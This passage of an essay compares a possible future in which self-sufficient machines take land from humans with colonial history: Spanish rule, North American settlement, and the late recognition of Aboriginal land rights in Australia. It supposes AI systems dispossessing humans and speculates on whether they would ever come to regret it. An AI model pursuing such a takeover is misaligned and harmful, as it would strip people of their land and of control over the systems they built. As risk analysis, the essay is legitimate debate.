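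Conquerors have often needed the people they conquered. Spain wanted labour and tribute from Mexico and Peru, so it had a reason to keep villages working, and Spanish courts sometimes defended the villages' land. Fur traders in North America relied on Native trappers and left most of the country to them. Farmers who came later wanted the land but not the people living on it. Machines that could do all their own work would be in a similar position to those farmers, which makes it more likely that humans would lose their land.

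It also helped that both sides were human. Native Americans could learn English, marry settlers, hire lawyers and eventually vote. Some of the conquerors' descendants came to think their ancestors had done wrong, and changed the law. The census counted about 237,000 Native people in 1900 and 9.7 million in 2020, including those who also reported another race. Part of the increase is due to far more people choosing to identify as Native.

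Australia went through a similar change, which Miller's example leaves out. In 1992, 204 years after the first British settlers arrived, its High Court ruled that Aboriginal land rights had survived colonisation. By the early 2020s courts had recognised such rights over about 40% of the country. But the High Court also held that these rights ended where land had become private freehold, so they survive mostly in remote, dry areas that few settlers had bought.

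AIs might reach the same conclusion sooner, since they learn from human writing that includes these regrets. But they might never reach it, and humans could not intermarry with them or outvote them. Two centuries would be a very long time to wait if machine industry doubled every year.

Humans' clearest advantage is that they are here first and are building the AIs. They still choose how to train AIs and write the laws AIs work under, whereas the Sioux had no say in how American children were brought up and Aboriginal people did not write the laws of the British Empire. Humans also know how earlier peoples lost their land, as when the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux.
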